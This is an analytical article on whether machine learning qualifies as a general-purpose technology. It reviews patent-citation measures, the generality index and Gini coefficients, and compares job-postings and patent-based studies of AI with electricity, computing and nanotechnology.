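# Empirical tests of whether machine learning is a general-purpose technology

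## What makes a technology general-purpose, and how the criteria are measured

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that leads to further invention in those industries. The usual examples are the steam engine, electricity, computers and the internet. (Economists shorten the term to GPT, which is unrelated to the AI models of that name.) In recent years several economists have proposed adding machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Other writers have proposed blockchain, nanotechnology, 3D printing and cloud computing. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, object that most such proposals rest on widespread interest in the technology, which is only one part of the definition.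 The other parts are harder to measure. Economists had worked on measuring them for years, mostly with patents and mostly for electricity and computers, before anyone applied their methods to AI.

### The three criteria

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the idea its standard form in 1995, when they wrote of technologies with "the potential for pervasive use in a wide range of sectors" and with "technological dynamism". In 2010 Bresnahan restated the definition as three criteria, which the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) and most empirical work have adopted. A general-purpose technology

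1. is in wide use across the economy,
2. has room to keep getting better technically, and
3. makes new inventions possible in application sectors, meaning the industries that use the technology as opposed to those that produce it.

Innovation in application sectors is the most important criterion in the theory. An ordinary invention raises an economy's potential output once, and further investment in it then brings diminishing returns. With a general-purpose technology, the industries that use it invent new applications, which give producers a reason to improve the technology, and the improvements make more applications possible. Each round of this cycle raises output again. A technology could be widely used without starting the cycle.

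Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology. Its early uses were street lighting and street railways. Factories then replaced steam engines and water wheels with electric motors, which at first drove groups of machines and only later individual ones. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (Kander, Enflo and Schön, 2007) summarises the benefits earlier historians saw in that change: factories lost less energy in moving power around the building, workers had better conditions and better control of their machines, and owners could expand a plant gradually. Households got washing machines, vacuum cleaners and refrigerators. According to Goldfarb and colleagues, these later inventions were the main drivers of productivity growth.

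The productivity gains took decades to arrive. Industry began using the dynamo in the 1880s. According to histories brought together in Petralia (2017), *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT*, electricity supplied just over half of mechanical drive in the United States by 1920, and American productivity surged over the following decade. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that the surge was a delayed effect of the dynamo. Part of the delay is a coordination problem, since firms hesitate to redesign factories around a technology that is still crude, and producers hesitate to refine a technology that few factories can use. In a model by Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg, measured output even falls at first, because firms divert resources from production into developing the new equipment. Graham and Iacopetta (2008), in *Nanotechnology and the Emergence of a General Purpose Technology*,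 note that the data have not supported that mechanism.

Some economists also doubt that general-purpose technologies explain economic growth. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, found no generalised productivity boost from the spread of electrical power in the early twentieth century, and the gains varied widely between countries and industries. Whether a technology meets the three criteria therefore doesn't determine how much it adds to national output.

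### Turning the criteria into numbers

None of the criteria has a built-in unit of measurement. Researchers have mostly tried to measure them with patents, because a patent records its date, the technology classes the patent office assigned it, and the earlier patents it builds on. *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data* (Hall and Trajtenberg, 2004) explains that applicants must disclose the earlier work they know of, but the patent examiner decides on the final list. A citation from a later patent is called a forward citation. Many forward citations suggest that an invention mattered, and forward citations from many different fields suggest that it mattered widely.

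For ongoing improvement, the simplest measure is growth in the number of patents on the technology. Wide use and innovation in application sectors call for a measure of spread, and the one most common in patent research is the generality index. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of a patent's forward citations that come from each technology class, the index is one minus the sum of the squared shares:

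G = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Suppose a patent's citations are split evenly over four classes. Each share is 0.25 and its square is 0.0625, so the squares add up to 0.25 and the index is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If 90% of the citations come from one class and 10% from another, the squares are 0.81 and 0.01, and the index is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. A patent whose citations all come from a single class scores 0. The highest possible score with n classes is 1 − 1/n, which approaches 1 as n grows but never reaches it.

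The index is generally too low for patents with few citations. A patent with one citation scores 0 regardless of its real influence, because a single citation cannot come from two classes. Hall and Trajtenberg therefore multiply the index by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of citations. This raises a score of 0.75 to only 0.76 for a patent with 100 citations, but to 1.00, the maximum, for a patent with four citations from four different classes. The correction removes the bias on average, but the scores of rarely cited patents remain very noisy.

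The other common measure of spread is the Gini coefficient, which is also used to study income inequality. It takes the differences between all pairs of industries and scales them so that 0 means perfect equality and values close to 1 mean that one industry accounts for all the use. If four industries use a technology equally, the coefficient is 0. If one of the four accounts for all the use, it is 0.75, the maximum for four industries.

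The two scales run in opposite directions, so a generality index of 0.75 over four classes is the widest spread possible, while a Gini coefficient of 0.75 over four industries is the narrowest. Only the Gini coefficient changes when industries that do not use the technology are added to the data. If four industries use a technology equally and four non-using industries are added, the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.5, but one minus the sum of squared shares stays at 0.75 because a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. Goldfarb and colleagues prefer the Gini coefficient because it reflects whether many industries have little or no share, but the result depends on which industries the researcher counts as possible users.

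Graham and Iacopetta had already brought the Gini coefficient into patent research. Earlier researchers had read a high generality index as evidence of both wide use and follow-on innovation. To separate the two, Graham and Iacopetta measured how evenly knowledge from nanotechnology patents flowed into other patent classes. They compared nanotechnology with information technology, a widely accepted general-purpose technology, and with the combustion engine, which served mainly the car industry. Including a narrow technology helps show whether the measure can distinguish general-purpose technologies from other major inventions.

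### Conflicting signals from three million patents

Hall and Trajtenberg made the first broad attempt to find general-purpose technologies in patent data without naming a candidate beforehand. They started from about three million US patents granted between 1967 and 1999 and the citations those patents received between 1975 and 2002. Most of their analysis covers the 780 most highly cited patents, each with more than three times as many citations as a patent at the 99th percentile. They calculated several indicators: generality, the generality of the citing patents, patent growth in the patent's own class and in the classes that cited it, and the average time citations took to arrive. They included citation time because a technology that takes decades to spread should keep receiving citations for longer.

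Hall and Trajtenberg write that the measures "clearly give contradictory messages when taken separately". The patents that ranked highest on generality were mostly in chemicals. Ranking by growth favoured computing and communications, and ranking by citation lag favoured old, slow-moving fields such as packaging.

Some of the conflict came from the patent classification system. The US patent office split chemistry, effectively one large field, into many classes, while some areas of physics had a single class. A chemical patent cited only by other chemical patents could therefore look general. Hall and Trajtenberg tried five classifications, including two that sorted citations by industry instead of technology, which in principle fits the definition better. But the table that converted patent classes into industries was based on Canadian examiners' work from 1990 to 1993, before software and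 internet patents were common, and the industry versions failed to pick out those patents.

Hall and Trajtenberg kept only the patents that ranked in the top fifth of the 780 on generality, on the generality of the patents citing them and on the growth of their patent class. Twenty patents passed under at least one of the five classifications. Eighteen belonged to information and communication technology, many of them in object-oriented software and internet commerce. The other two covered absorbable surgical sutures and a process useful in papermaking and sewage treatment. They called this "a qualified success". The list looks plausible for the 1980s and 1990s, but that is because readers already believed that computing was a general-purpose technology, and Hall and Trajtenberg chose the top-fifth cut-off themselves. They add that semiconductor firms had begun to build up patents as a defence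 against lawsuits, which may have inflated both patent growth and citations in the fields that dominated the list.

### Electricity as a test case

A working measure should identify electricity as a general-purpose technology, since almost nobody disputes that it is one. Electricity failed this test in *Was electricity a general purpose technology?* (Moser and Nicholas, 2004). According to Kander and colleagues, the study sorted American patents from the 1920s into electrical, chemical, mechanical and other inventions, and traced the citations they received between 1976 and 2002. It measured originality by the number of citations a patent makes to earlier work, with fewer citations counting as more original.

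When granted, electrical patents were broader in scope and more original than patents in other fields. But they did worse on forward citations, which were fewer per patent, came from a narrower range of industries, and followed the grant by a shorter time on average. Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity did not qualify as a general-purpose technology, and that chemicals and other fields met the criteria at least as well.

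Kander and colleagues reply that citations are the wrong measure, because inventors stop citing an idea once it is general enough to become common knowledge. The maker of a new electric lamp or power tool, for example, does not cite the electrical patents of the 1880s. They also object that Moser and Nicholas counted inventions in electrical technology itself and played down inventions in the industries that used electricity, where, according to the theory, most of the benefit arises. Kander and colleagues' own study of Swedish industry, which does not use patents, found that electrification had a strong effect on energy productivity in machinery and chemicals.

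The study also counts only citations from 1976 onwards, so it misses roughly the first half-century after the patents were granted, when most follow-on invention would have happened. It is therefore better evidence of which 1920s inventions people still cited at the end of the century than of which ones spread in their own time.

Petralia took the failure as a reason to drop forward citations altogether, and used three indicators that can be read from patents in the year they appear:

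- **Ongoing improvement** is the average yearly growth in the number of patents in a field.
- **Wide use** comes from text mining. A program searches the full text of patents outside the electrical category for electrical vocabulary, and Petralia counts the share of technology classes in which it occurs.
- **Innovation in application sectors** comes from co-classification, the assignment of one patent to several technology classes. Petralia reads it as a sign that an invention needed advances in several fields at once, and counts how many classes outside its own category a technology appears with.

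Petralia's example is a patent for a magnetic tape recorder that the Ampex Corporation obtained in 1960. The patent's main class falls under computers and communications, and it cites only patents in that category and in mechanics, so a citation count would miss the recorder's dependence on electricity. But the text is full of electrical terms, and the patent has a second class, for controlling the recorder's motion, that Petralia counts as electrical.

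Electricity meets the criteria on these indicators. Electrical patents grew faster than patents in any other broad category, from about 1% of US patents in 1850 to almost 10% in 1930. Electrical vocabulary appeared in fewer than 5% of non-electrical patent classes in 1850 and in more than 80% by the 1930s. By the early 1920s, electrical technology also shared patents with a wider variety of outside classes than any other category did.

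*Mapping General Purpose Technologies with Patent Data* (Petralia, 2020) extended the method to computers and communications, and the accompanying dataset, *GPT Indicators* (2020), covers every US patent class since 1920. The indicators are quicker than citations and closer to what the criteria describe. But Petralia designed them after citation measures had failed on electricity and then tested them on electricity, so their success there is weaker evidence than if the method had been fixed in advance. A patent that uses electrical words is also less closely connected to electricity than one that builds on an electrical invention.

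### The missing threshold and the wait for citations

No score on any of these scales marks the point at which a technology becomes general-purpose. Researchers instead rank technologies against one another, so the result depends on which technologies they include. Rousseau and Jovanovic (2004) found electrification more pervasive than information technology, but information technology clearly ahead on improvement and on spawning new inventions. A rule requiring first place on all three criteria would therefore reject both, although both are accepted as general-purpose technologies. Researchers also have no independent list of true general-purpose technologies against which to check a ranking, a limitation Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge in their own method, which uses job advertisements.

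Tests that rely on forward citations also have to wait for those citations to accumulate. Hall and Trajtenberg estimate that a patent receives just over half of its citations within six years of the application. In their data, average generality falls steeply for patents filed after about 1993, but only because those patents had less time to collect citations before the records ended. Goldfarb and colleagues say that meaningful citation data take about a decade to accumulate. A patent filed in 2015 reached that age in 2025, but most of the detailed tests of machine learning use data that end in 2019.

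## The test with job postings

Job advertisements become available years before patent citations do. A company that wants to use a new technology usually needs people who understand it, and it names the skill in its advertisements. Goldfarb and colleagues used these advertisements to compare machine learning with other new technologies while most of them were still spreading. Their study came out as a working paper in February 2022 and in the journal *Research Policy* in 2023. The figures below come from the working paper.

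Goldfarb and colleagues had two reasons to expect job postings to change before patents. Firms need skilled staff to invent, so they recruit them before they have anything to patent, and the patent office then takes about three years on average to grant an application. Postings also cover firms that adopt a technology without inventing anything, which patents do not record. But in a 2021 draft of the study, the researchers pointed out that employers stop naming a skill once it is commonplace, as they did with email. Postings are therefore informative only from a technology's first commercial use until it becomes routine.

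### From advertisements to four measures

The test used 202 million US job postings from January 2010 to October 2019. Burning Glass Technologies, the labour-market data company where Taska worked, gathered them from more than 40,000 online job boards, removed duplicates and tagged each posting with skills from a list of 17,422. The economists Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn had found the postings generally representative of the US job market, though skilled work was somewhat overrepresented.

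Goldfarb and colleagues took their candidates from the "hype cycle", a list of much-discussed new technologies that the consultancy Gartner has published since 1995. They kept the 21 technologies listed up to 2019 that also existed as skills in the Burning Glass data, including machine learning, cloud computing, nanotechnology and the gene-editing method CRISPR. They left out tablets, mobile phones and drones, which were too broad to match to particular skills. Some of the 21, such as the radio tags that shops use to track stock, were never serious candidates, so a method that ranked them highly would be suspect.

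A posting counts towards a technology if it lists at least one matching skill, so one posting can count towards several. It counts as a research posting if it lists at least one skill from four groups that Burning Glass labels research methodology, laboratory research, medical research and clinical research. About 4.3 million postings qualify, or 2% of the total. The three criteria then become four measures:

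1. **Wide use** is the Gini coefficient of all the technology's postings across industries.
2. **Ongoing improvement** is the number of research postings.
3. A second measure of ongoing improvement is the share of the technology's postings that are research postings.
4. **Innovation in application sectors** is the Gini coefficient of the research postings across industries.

The industries are the roughly 100 at the three-digit level of the North American Industry Classification System. Goldfarb and colleagues rank the technologies on each of the four measures and look for those near the top on all of them.

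The definition of research is a weak point. Goldfarb and colleagues identified research jobs by skills instead of job titles so that market research would not count. Yet one of their examples of a research posting, under virtual reality, is a vice-president's job at the lender Synchrony Financial, with skills that include market research, consumer behaviour and focus groups. They accept that they also miss some real research jobs, but argue that this does not affect the comparison as long as it happens to all technologies in similar ways. That is doubtful because three of the four skill groups concern laboratories and medicine, so the definition probably identifies CRISPR researchers more reliably than computer scientists.

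### Results for 2019

Goldfarb and colleagues first ranked 16 technologies, setting aside five that overlap heavily with machine learning. The table gives the 2019 values for the four leading candidates and, for contrast, CRISPR and nanotechnology. Ranks out of 16 are in brackets.

| Technology | All postings | Gini, all postings | Research postings | Research share | Gini, research postings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
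| Machine learning | 152,002 | 0.65 (5) | 19,772 (1) | 13.0% (4) | 0.60 (1) |
| Cloud computing | 590,189 | 0.62 (3) | 11,274 (2) | 1.9% (13) | 0.63 (2) |
| Robotics | 105,108 | 0.57 (2) | 6,405 (3) | 6.1% (7) | 0.64 (3) |
| Telecommunications | 411,262 | 0.55 (1) | 6,354 (4) | 1.6% (14) | 0.74 (5) |
| CRISPR | 3,670 | 0.95 (15) | 2,609 (5) | 71.1% (1) | 0.90 (11) |
| Nanotechnology | 1,081 | 0.90 (14) | 441 (12) | 40.8% (2) | 0.94 (13) |

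Machine learning did best on research, where it had the most postings and the most even spread. It ranked only fifth on wide use, behind telecommunications, robotics, cloud computing and service-oriented architecture. The last of these is a way of building software from separate services, and few people regard it as a general-purpose technology. Research made up a much larger share of the postings for CRISPR and nanotechnology, but both had few postings overall and appeared in few industries.

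There is no formula for combining the four measures. Goldfarb and colleagues give particular weight to the last one, which stands for innovation in application sectors. Machine learning leads only slightly on this measure, at 0.60 against 0.63 for cloud computing and 0.64 for robotics, and they do not rule out either of those or telecommunications as general-purpose technologies. The technologies differ more clearly in how their two Gini coefficients compare. Telecommunications research was far more concentrated than telecommunications work in general (0.74 against 0.55), and robotics showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Machine-learning research was spread more evenly than machine-learning work in general.

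The third criterion concerns only the industries that use a technology, but a Gini coefficient does not separate them from the industries that produce it. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, studied AI hiring in the same Burning Glass data and left out information and professional services because these two sectors are the main suppliers of AI services. The appendix of Goldfarb and colleagues lists research postings by sector, and from it one can calculate that these two sectors had 31% of the machine-learning research postings assigned to a sector in 2019, down from 44% in 2010. Their share for cloud computing in 2019 was 43%. Finance had 18% of the machine-learning research postings and manufacturing 13%, with smaller numbers in education, health care and retail. More than two-thirds of this recruitment was therefore outside the main supplier sectors,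 which is the most direct support in the data for the third criterion.

### The same test in 2010

In 2010 employers posted only 7,255 machine-learning jobs, 989 of them in research. The Gini coefficient was 0.78 for all postings and 0.86 for research postings. Only telecommunications combined wide use (0.56) with many research postings (4,044) in a wide range of industries (0.67). Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that machine learning would not have looked like a general-purpose technology at that time. They attribute the change since then to the rise of deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI, whose commercial potential became clear after an image-recognition contest in 2012.

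This conclusion is based on the size of the coefficients. By rank, machine learning already looked like a fairly strong candidate in 2010, two years before the contest. Among the 14 of the 16 technologies that had postings that year, it ranked seventh on wide use and third on each of the other three measures, according to a calculation from the same tables. Without a threshold for the Gini coefficient, the data can't be used to determine whether machine learning failed the test in 2010.

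Having few postings also pushes the Gini coefficient up. Quantum computing had 11 research postings in 2010, which could cover at most 11 of about 100 industries. Its coefficient therefore could not have been much below 0.89, however widely employers wanted the skill. Machine-learning research postings grew twentyfold between 2010 and 2019, and some of the fall in their coefficient may reflect that growth.

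### The machine-learning cluster

The five technologies missing from the first ranking are data science, data mining (searching large datasets for patterns), big data, business intelligence (software for reporting on a company's own data) and natural language processing (software that handles human language). Employers often ask for several of these at once. In 2019, 54% of postings for natural language processing and 36% of those for data science also listed machine learning. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore treated these five and machine learning as one cluster. They chose machine learning to represent the cluster because it was the one other economists had most often proposed as general-purpose.

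Leaving out the other five improves machine learning's position. The next table, calculated from the study's tables, ranks the six among all 21 technologies.

| Technology | Gini, all postings | Research postings | Research share | Gini, research postings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0.65 (9) | 19,772 (2) | 13.0% (6) | 0.60 (4) |
| Data science | 0.56 (4) | 26,527 (1) | 14.1% (5) | 0.55 (2) |
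| Data mining | 0.49 (2) | 13,499 (3) | 14.3% (4) | 0.51 (1) |
| Business intelligence | 0.42 (1) | 10,921 (6) | 3.2% (16) | 0.56 (3) |
| Big data | 0.63 (joint 7) | 12,540 (4) | 4.8% (12) | 0.64 (joint 6) |
| Natural language processing | 0.67 (10) | 4,250 (9) | 10.8% (8) | 0.73 (9) |

On the four measures, machine learning falls from fifth to ninth, first to second, fourth to sixth, and first to fourth. Data science ranks above it on all four, and data mining on three. Goldfarb and colleagues reply that the candidate for a general-purpose technology is the cluster as a whole, much as historians credit the progress of machine tools in the nineteenth century to a group of related inventions rather than a single one. The wider ranking fits that reply, since members of the cluster take the first four places both for the number of research postings and for how evenly those postings are spread.

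With this reply, the result depends on which technologies are included in the cluster. Business intelligence is the most widely used member, but it is only loosely linked to machine learning. In 2019, 10% of machine-learning postings also listed business intelligence, and 4% of business-intelligence postings listed machine learning. Cloud computing is counted as a rival, even though 19% of machine-learning postings listed it and 5% of cloud-computing postings listed machine learning. Companies were also advertising for business intelligence in large numbers in 2010, before the boom in machine learning, so its wide use is little evidence about newer methods. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from shared postings whether two skills are different names for the same thing, an old technology and its replacement, or tools that people use together. They also score the six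 members separately and give no score for the cluster as a whole.

Natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, was the only member in which they saw no signs of a general-purpose technology.

### Checking the measures against patents

Goldfarb and colleagues checked their measures against patents. They adapted Petralia's method and searched for patents granted between 2010 and 2019, using the Burning Glass skills as keywords. They dropped polymer science because its only keyword was too generic, which left 20 technologies. For each technology and year, they counted the patents as a sign of ongoing improvement, and the patent classes those patents appeared in as a sign of wide use.

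Three of the four measures correlated with patents in the expected direction. Technologies with more research postings had more patents in more classes, and so did technologies with lower Gini coefficients. The estimates imply that a technology whose Gini coefficient, calculated from all postings, was 0.1 lower had about 44% more patents in the same year.

Technologies with higher research shares, by contrast, had fewer patents and fewer classes. In the 2021 draft, Goldfarb and colleagues called this an exception to the expected pattern and attributed it to small research-heavy fields that are weak on the other measures. In the 2022 version, they state that they had no expectation about the direction. But their ranking still counts a high share in a technology's favour, which their own patent comparison does not support, so machine learning's high research share is weak evidence that it is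 a general-purpose technology.

A harder test is whether postings predict patents five years later, after controlling for past patents. All four measures predicted the number of patents, though the research share again had a negative sign. Only the Gini coefficient of research postings predicted the number of patent classes. The effect was small (a coefficient 0.1 lower went with about 2% more classes) and also held over four years but not over six. Postings therefore predicted how much patenting would follow but gave little indication of how widely it would spread, which matters more for identifying a general-purpose technology.

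The five-year regressions have 100 observations, from 20 technologies over five years, but the same technologies recur every year, so the data contain less information than 100 independent observations would. Using the same keywords to find postings and patents is another problem, because a broad term such as "cloud computing" will tend to find many of both. The results also changed between versions of the paper. In the draft, which used 16 technologies and a different statistical specification, the Gini coefficient of all postings predicted every patent measure, while the Gini coefficient of research postings predicted none of them reliably. The research coefficient did predict later patents for technologies with fewer than 20 patents in 2010, where Goldfarb and colleagues expected postings to be furthest ahead of patents.

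### What postings leave out

A job posting may not lead to a hire, and an employer may list a fashionable skill to look modern. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The second is a particular concern for this study because it picks its technologies from lists of hyped ones, although the problem affects all 21 to some extent.

They also accept that researchers can use a tool without improving it, as most people who use microscopes do. They reply that research postings are a necessary condition for continued improvement but not proof of it, because a technology that few researchers work with is unlikely to keep improving. This reply addresses the second criterion. For the third, a biologist who uses machine learning to find a drug is exactly the kind of user the theory describes, provided that the work leads to an invention, which cannot be determined from postings.

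Firms that buy AI from a supplier may never advertise for anyone who can build it. Acemoglu and colleagues note that this makes postings understate the use of AI. If the buyers are mostly outside the technology sector, postings will also look more concentrated than actual use, which probably lowers machine learning's ranking. The same problem affects cloud computing, which is itself a rented service.

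The method can also miss technologies that are too young, such as quantum computing, or so familiar that employers no longer mention them, such as electricity. It produces a ranking, and Goldfarb and colleagues claim only that the machine-learning cluster is "relatively likely" to be general-purpose. Their closest benchmark is telecommunications, which other researchers had already classed as general-purpose. Machine learning did better than telecommunications on all three research measures in 2019, but telecommunications was the more mature technology.

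### Postings since 2019

Lightcast, the successor to Burning Glass, still collects the postings, and its recent figures show AI skills in more jobs across the economy. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 2.6% of US postings in 2025 asked for at least one AI skill. The share rose between 2024 and 2025 in all 15 sectors that the report covers:

| Sector | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
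| Information | 7.8% | 13.2% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| Finance and insurance | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Manufacturing | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Education | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Retail | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Transport and warehousing | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Waste management and administrative services | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The distribution did not become more even, although every sector grew. The Gini coefficient calculated from the shares of all 15 sectors was 0.41 for 2024 and 0.42 for 2025, because the information sector, already far ahead, grew faster than most. These values are not comparable with the 0.65 for machine learning in 2019, which uses about 100 narrower industries. The 15 sectors also leave out construction and health care, and health accounts for about a fifth of all US postings in PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026).

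The list of AI skills has also changed. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports more than 300 skills after 24 additions in the latest update, many of them related to AI agents. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* explains that the list also covers subjects such as AI ethics and governance. A longer list matches more postings, so part of any rise since 2019 may come from the added skills. However, separate data from the job site Indeed show a similar increase. Indeed Hiring Lab found that postings mentioning AI rose by more than 130% between early 2020 and the end of 2025, while total postings rose by about 6%.

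Most of the new demand is for people who use AI. PwC, also using Lightcast data, counted 1.12 million US postings with AI skills in 2025, 66% more than the year before, and divided them into jobs that need AI literacy or applied skills and jobs that need the advanced skills to develop AI. Developers made up at most 14% of AI jobs in any sector, with the highest share in manufacturing. This is good evidence of wide use but not of innovation in application sectors, because neither PwC nor Stanford HAI reports research postings separately, and an office worker who drafts letters with a chatbot and an engineer who designs a new product with one both count as users.

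## The tests with patents

Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring artificial intelligence*, applied all three criteria to US patents granted between 1990 and 2019. They studied AI as a whole, not only machine learning, and compared four ways of deciding which patents count as AI. They conclude that all four sets of patents are consistent with AI being a general-purpose technology, but their own comparison figures support this much better for some sets than for others.

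### Four ways to find an AI patent

Researchers don't agree on how to define an AI patent. The four methods for identifying them range from a simple keyword search to a trained program, and the largest set of patents is eleven times the size of the smallest.

| Method | What counts as an AI patent | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | The text contains a term from a list of AI vocabulary | 54,145 |
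| Science | The patent cites at least one research paper in AI | 178,004 |
| WIPO | The patent fits rules from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) that use keywords, classification codes or both | 158,652 |
| Patent office | A machine-learning program built by the US patent office labels the patent as AI | 595,047 |

The keyword list comes from an earlier study by the economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern. It has more than 40 terms, but Hötte and colleagues found that four of them (machine learning, neural network, robot and pattern recognition) are enough to find most of the patents. "Robot" has a large effect on the result. About 31% of keyword patents have a code for industrial operations, compared with 4% in the patent-office set, and the robot maker Fanuc is among the largest owners. A search for "robot" also finds the many robots that only follow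 fixed instructions, which *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) separates from those that use AI. Some of the breadth of the keyword set may therefore come from ordinary industrial robots.

The science method can only find AI in patents that cite research, and 34% of US patents granted in 2019 cited any. It favours fields close to universities, such as chemistry. Chemistry codes appear on 16% of its patents, compared with 1% to 3% in the other sets. The WIPO rules favour computing. They filter for the "physics" section of the patent classification, which includes computing, and 95% of the patents they find have a code from that section.

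The patent office trained its program on examples from eight areas, including machine learning, speech, computer vision and AI hardware, with randomly chosen patents as counter-examples. The program learned from the patents' text and citations, and reviewers checked a small sample of its decisions by hand. The program labels 16.6% of US patents granted in 2019 as AI, compared with about 3% under the narrowest method.

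Together, the four methods identify about 732,000 patents as AI, but all four agree on only 10,062, or 1.37%. The keyword set is the smallest, and its size limits the possible agreement to about 7% of the total. But the 10,062 patents are less than a fifth of the keyword set, so its size explains only part of the disagreement.

### Growth, generality and co-classification

Hötte and colleagues measured ongoing improvement by the yearly growth in the number of patents. They measured wide use by the generality index and by the number of different technology fields that cite an average patent. They measured innovation in application sectors by co-classification, following Petralia. Their patent classification has nine broad sections, divided into 136 classes and 674 subclasses. Most of their results use the sections because these are the furthest apart technically.

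The table compares the four AI sets with all US patents and five other technologies, using figures from the study's appendix. The values are averages over the whole period, except in the column for 2010 to 2019.

| Patents | Yearly growth, 1990–2019 | Yearly growth, 2010–2019 | Generality index | Sections citing each patent | Sections assigned to each patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI: keywords | 12% | 21% | 0.81 | 2.98 | 1.39 |
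| AI: science | 15% | 11% | 0.77 | 2.53 | 1.40 |
| AI: WIPO | 14% | 18% | 0.76 | 2.57 | 1.36 |
| AI: patent office | 13% | 12% | 0.73 | 2.38 | 1.27 |
| All US patents | 5% | 8% | 0.83 | 2.14 | 1.36 |
| Computing | 13% | 12% | 0.70 | 2.17 | 1.36 |
| Wireless communications | 21% | 19% | 0.68 | 2.14 | 1.32 |
| Biochemistry and genetic engineering | 8% | 9% | 0.78 | 2.15 | 1.80 |
| Nanotechnology | 8% | −2% | 0.82 | 3.08 | 2.48 |
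| Climate technology | 8% | 14% | 0.81 | 2.77 | 2.47 |

The keyword patents grew fastest only in the last decade, when their yearly number nearly quintupled while the science and patent-office sets roughly doubled. Over the whole period they had the lowest average growth of the four sets, because they grew by only 9% a year in the 1990s and 5% in the 2000s, although the study's abstract describes them as having the highest growth. None of the differences between the four sets over the full period is statistically significant. Hötte and colleagues accept that the recent surge may partly reflect the popularity of a few buzzwords, especially "machine learning".

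All four sets grew significantly faster than US patents in general, but not significantly faster than computing patents. Wireless communications had a higher average than any of them. Fast growth therefore does little to distinguish AI from the rest of the computer industry.

The keyword set also has the highest generality index of the four, at 0.81, and the patent-office set has the lowest, at 0.73. These scores are calculated over nine sections, which makes the maximum 0.89. Calculated over 674 subclasses instead, the index hardly distinguishes the ten groups in the table, which all score between 0.91 and 0.98.

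Two measures of co-classification give opposite results for the patent-office set. In an average year it includes patents from 82% of the 136 classes, while each of the other AI sets covers about 60%. But its average patent belongs to only 1.27 sections, the fewest of any group in the table.

The patent-office set's high coverage is largely due to its size, because a single patent is enough for a class to count as covered. Suppose that one AI patent in 10,000 has a code from some rare class. The keyword set, with about 1,800 patents in an average year, has about a one in six chance of including such a patent that year. The patent-office set, with about 19,800, has about a six in seven chance. It would therefore cover more classes even if its patents were no more varied than the keyword set's.

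Averaging over patents removes this advantage. The larger set averages 1.27 sections per patent, so at least 73% of its patents belong to a single section. The patent office's broad definition probably includes many inventions that stay within computing or electronics. The WIPO set has the highest average at the finest level, 2.05 subclasses per patent, but Hötte and colleagues attribute this to the method, which uses classification codes to choose the patents.

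Growth in the number of patents that cite AI patents without being AI patents themselves is a more direct sign of innovation in application sectors than co-classification. From 2010 to 2019 this number grew by 6% to 10% a year, depending on which set of patents was used to define AI, compared with 5% for computing, 7% for nanotechnology and 9% for wireless communications. The result is favourable to AI, but "not AI" here means only that a patent is outside the chosen set. A patent outside the keyword set that cites one inside it is counted as not AI even if the patent office's program labels it as AI, so the smaller sets have more "outside" patents close to them.

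### Comparison with other patents

US patents as a whole score 0.83 on the generality index, higher than any of the AI sets. Hötte and colleagues call this a natural feature of the index, because US patents come from every field and so do the citations to them.

The explanation is reasonable, but it exposes a weakness in how Hötte and colleagues use the index. They pool all the citations to a set of patents, while Hall and Trajtenberg calculated the index for each patent. If four patents are cited equally often, each from only one section and each from a different one, every patent scores 0 but the set scores 0.75. A pooled index can therefore be high because the set mixes narrow inventions. A large random sample of US patents would score about 0.83 and look more general than AI.

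The number of sections that cite each patent avoids this problem, and it is higher for all four AI sets (2.38 to 2.98) than for patents in general (2.14). This is partly because AI patents are more likely to be cited at all. Among patents with at least one citation, the keyword set is still clearly ahead, with 3.44 sections against 2.81 for all patents, but the patent-office set, with 2.83, is not significantly different. In a separate count that leaves out citations from a patent's own section, the patent-office set falls slightly behind, at 2.26 against 2.39. The study also doesn't adjust for the number of citations, and a patent with many citations has more chances to be cited by different sections.

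Citation delay does not clearly distinguish AI from other inventions either. Hötte and colleagues treat a long delay as typical of general-purpose technologies, and the patents identified by keyword have the longest delay of the four AI sets. But for patents granted in the 2000s, the average delay was 9.1 to 9.9 years in the AI sets, compared with 9.2 years for all patents.

On these figures, the patent-office set gives weak evidence that machine learning is a general-purpose technology. It scores lower than patents in general on the generality index and on co-classification, and about the same on citing sections once uncited patents are left out. It is clearly ahead only on growth, where it matches computing. The keyword set gives much stronger evidence, since in the 2010s it had both the highest growth and the most citing sections per patent of all ten groups.

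### Can the measures recognise a general-purpose technology?

Computing does not do well on these measures, even though economists widely accept it as a general-purpose technology. Its generality index is 0.70, below every AI set and below patents in general, and it is only average on citing sections and co-classification. Citation measures had failed similarly on electricity.

Nanotechnology has the opposite result. It scores higher than all four AI sets on every measure of spread in the table, although its patent numbers fell in the 2010s. In the job postings that Goldfarb and colleagues studied, it ranked near the bottom for spread across industries. Both findings can be true because patent classes describe technical fields, not the industries that use an invention. Nanotechnology may contribute to inventions in many fields while few employers hire people to work on it.

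Climate technology is a harder case for the method because it did better than the science and patent-office AI sets on all the measures in the table in the 2010s, yet it is not a single technology. The label covers anything that helps limit climate change or adapt to it, from solar cells to building insulation. These inventions share a purpose but no technical principle.

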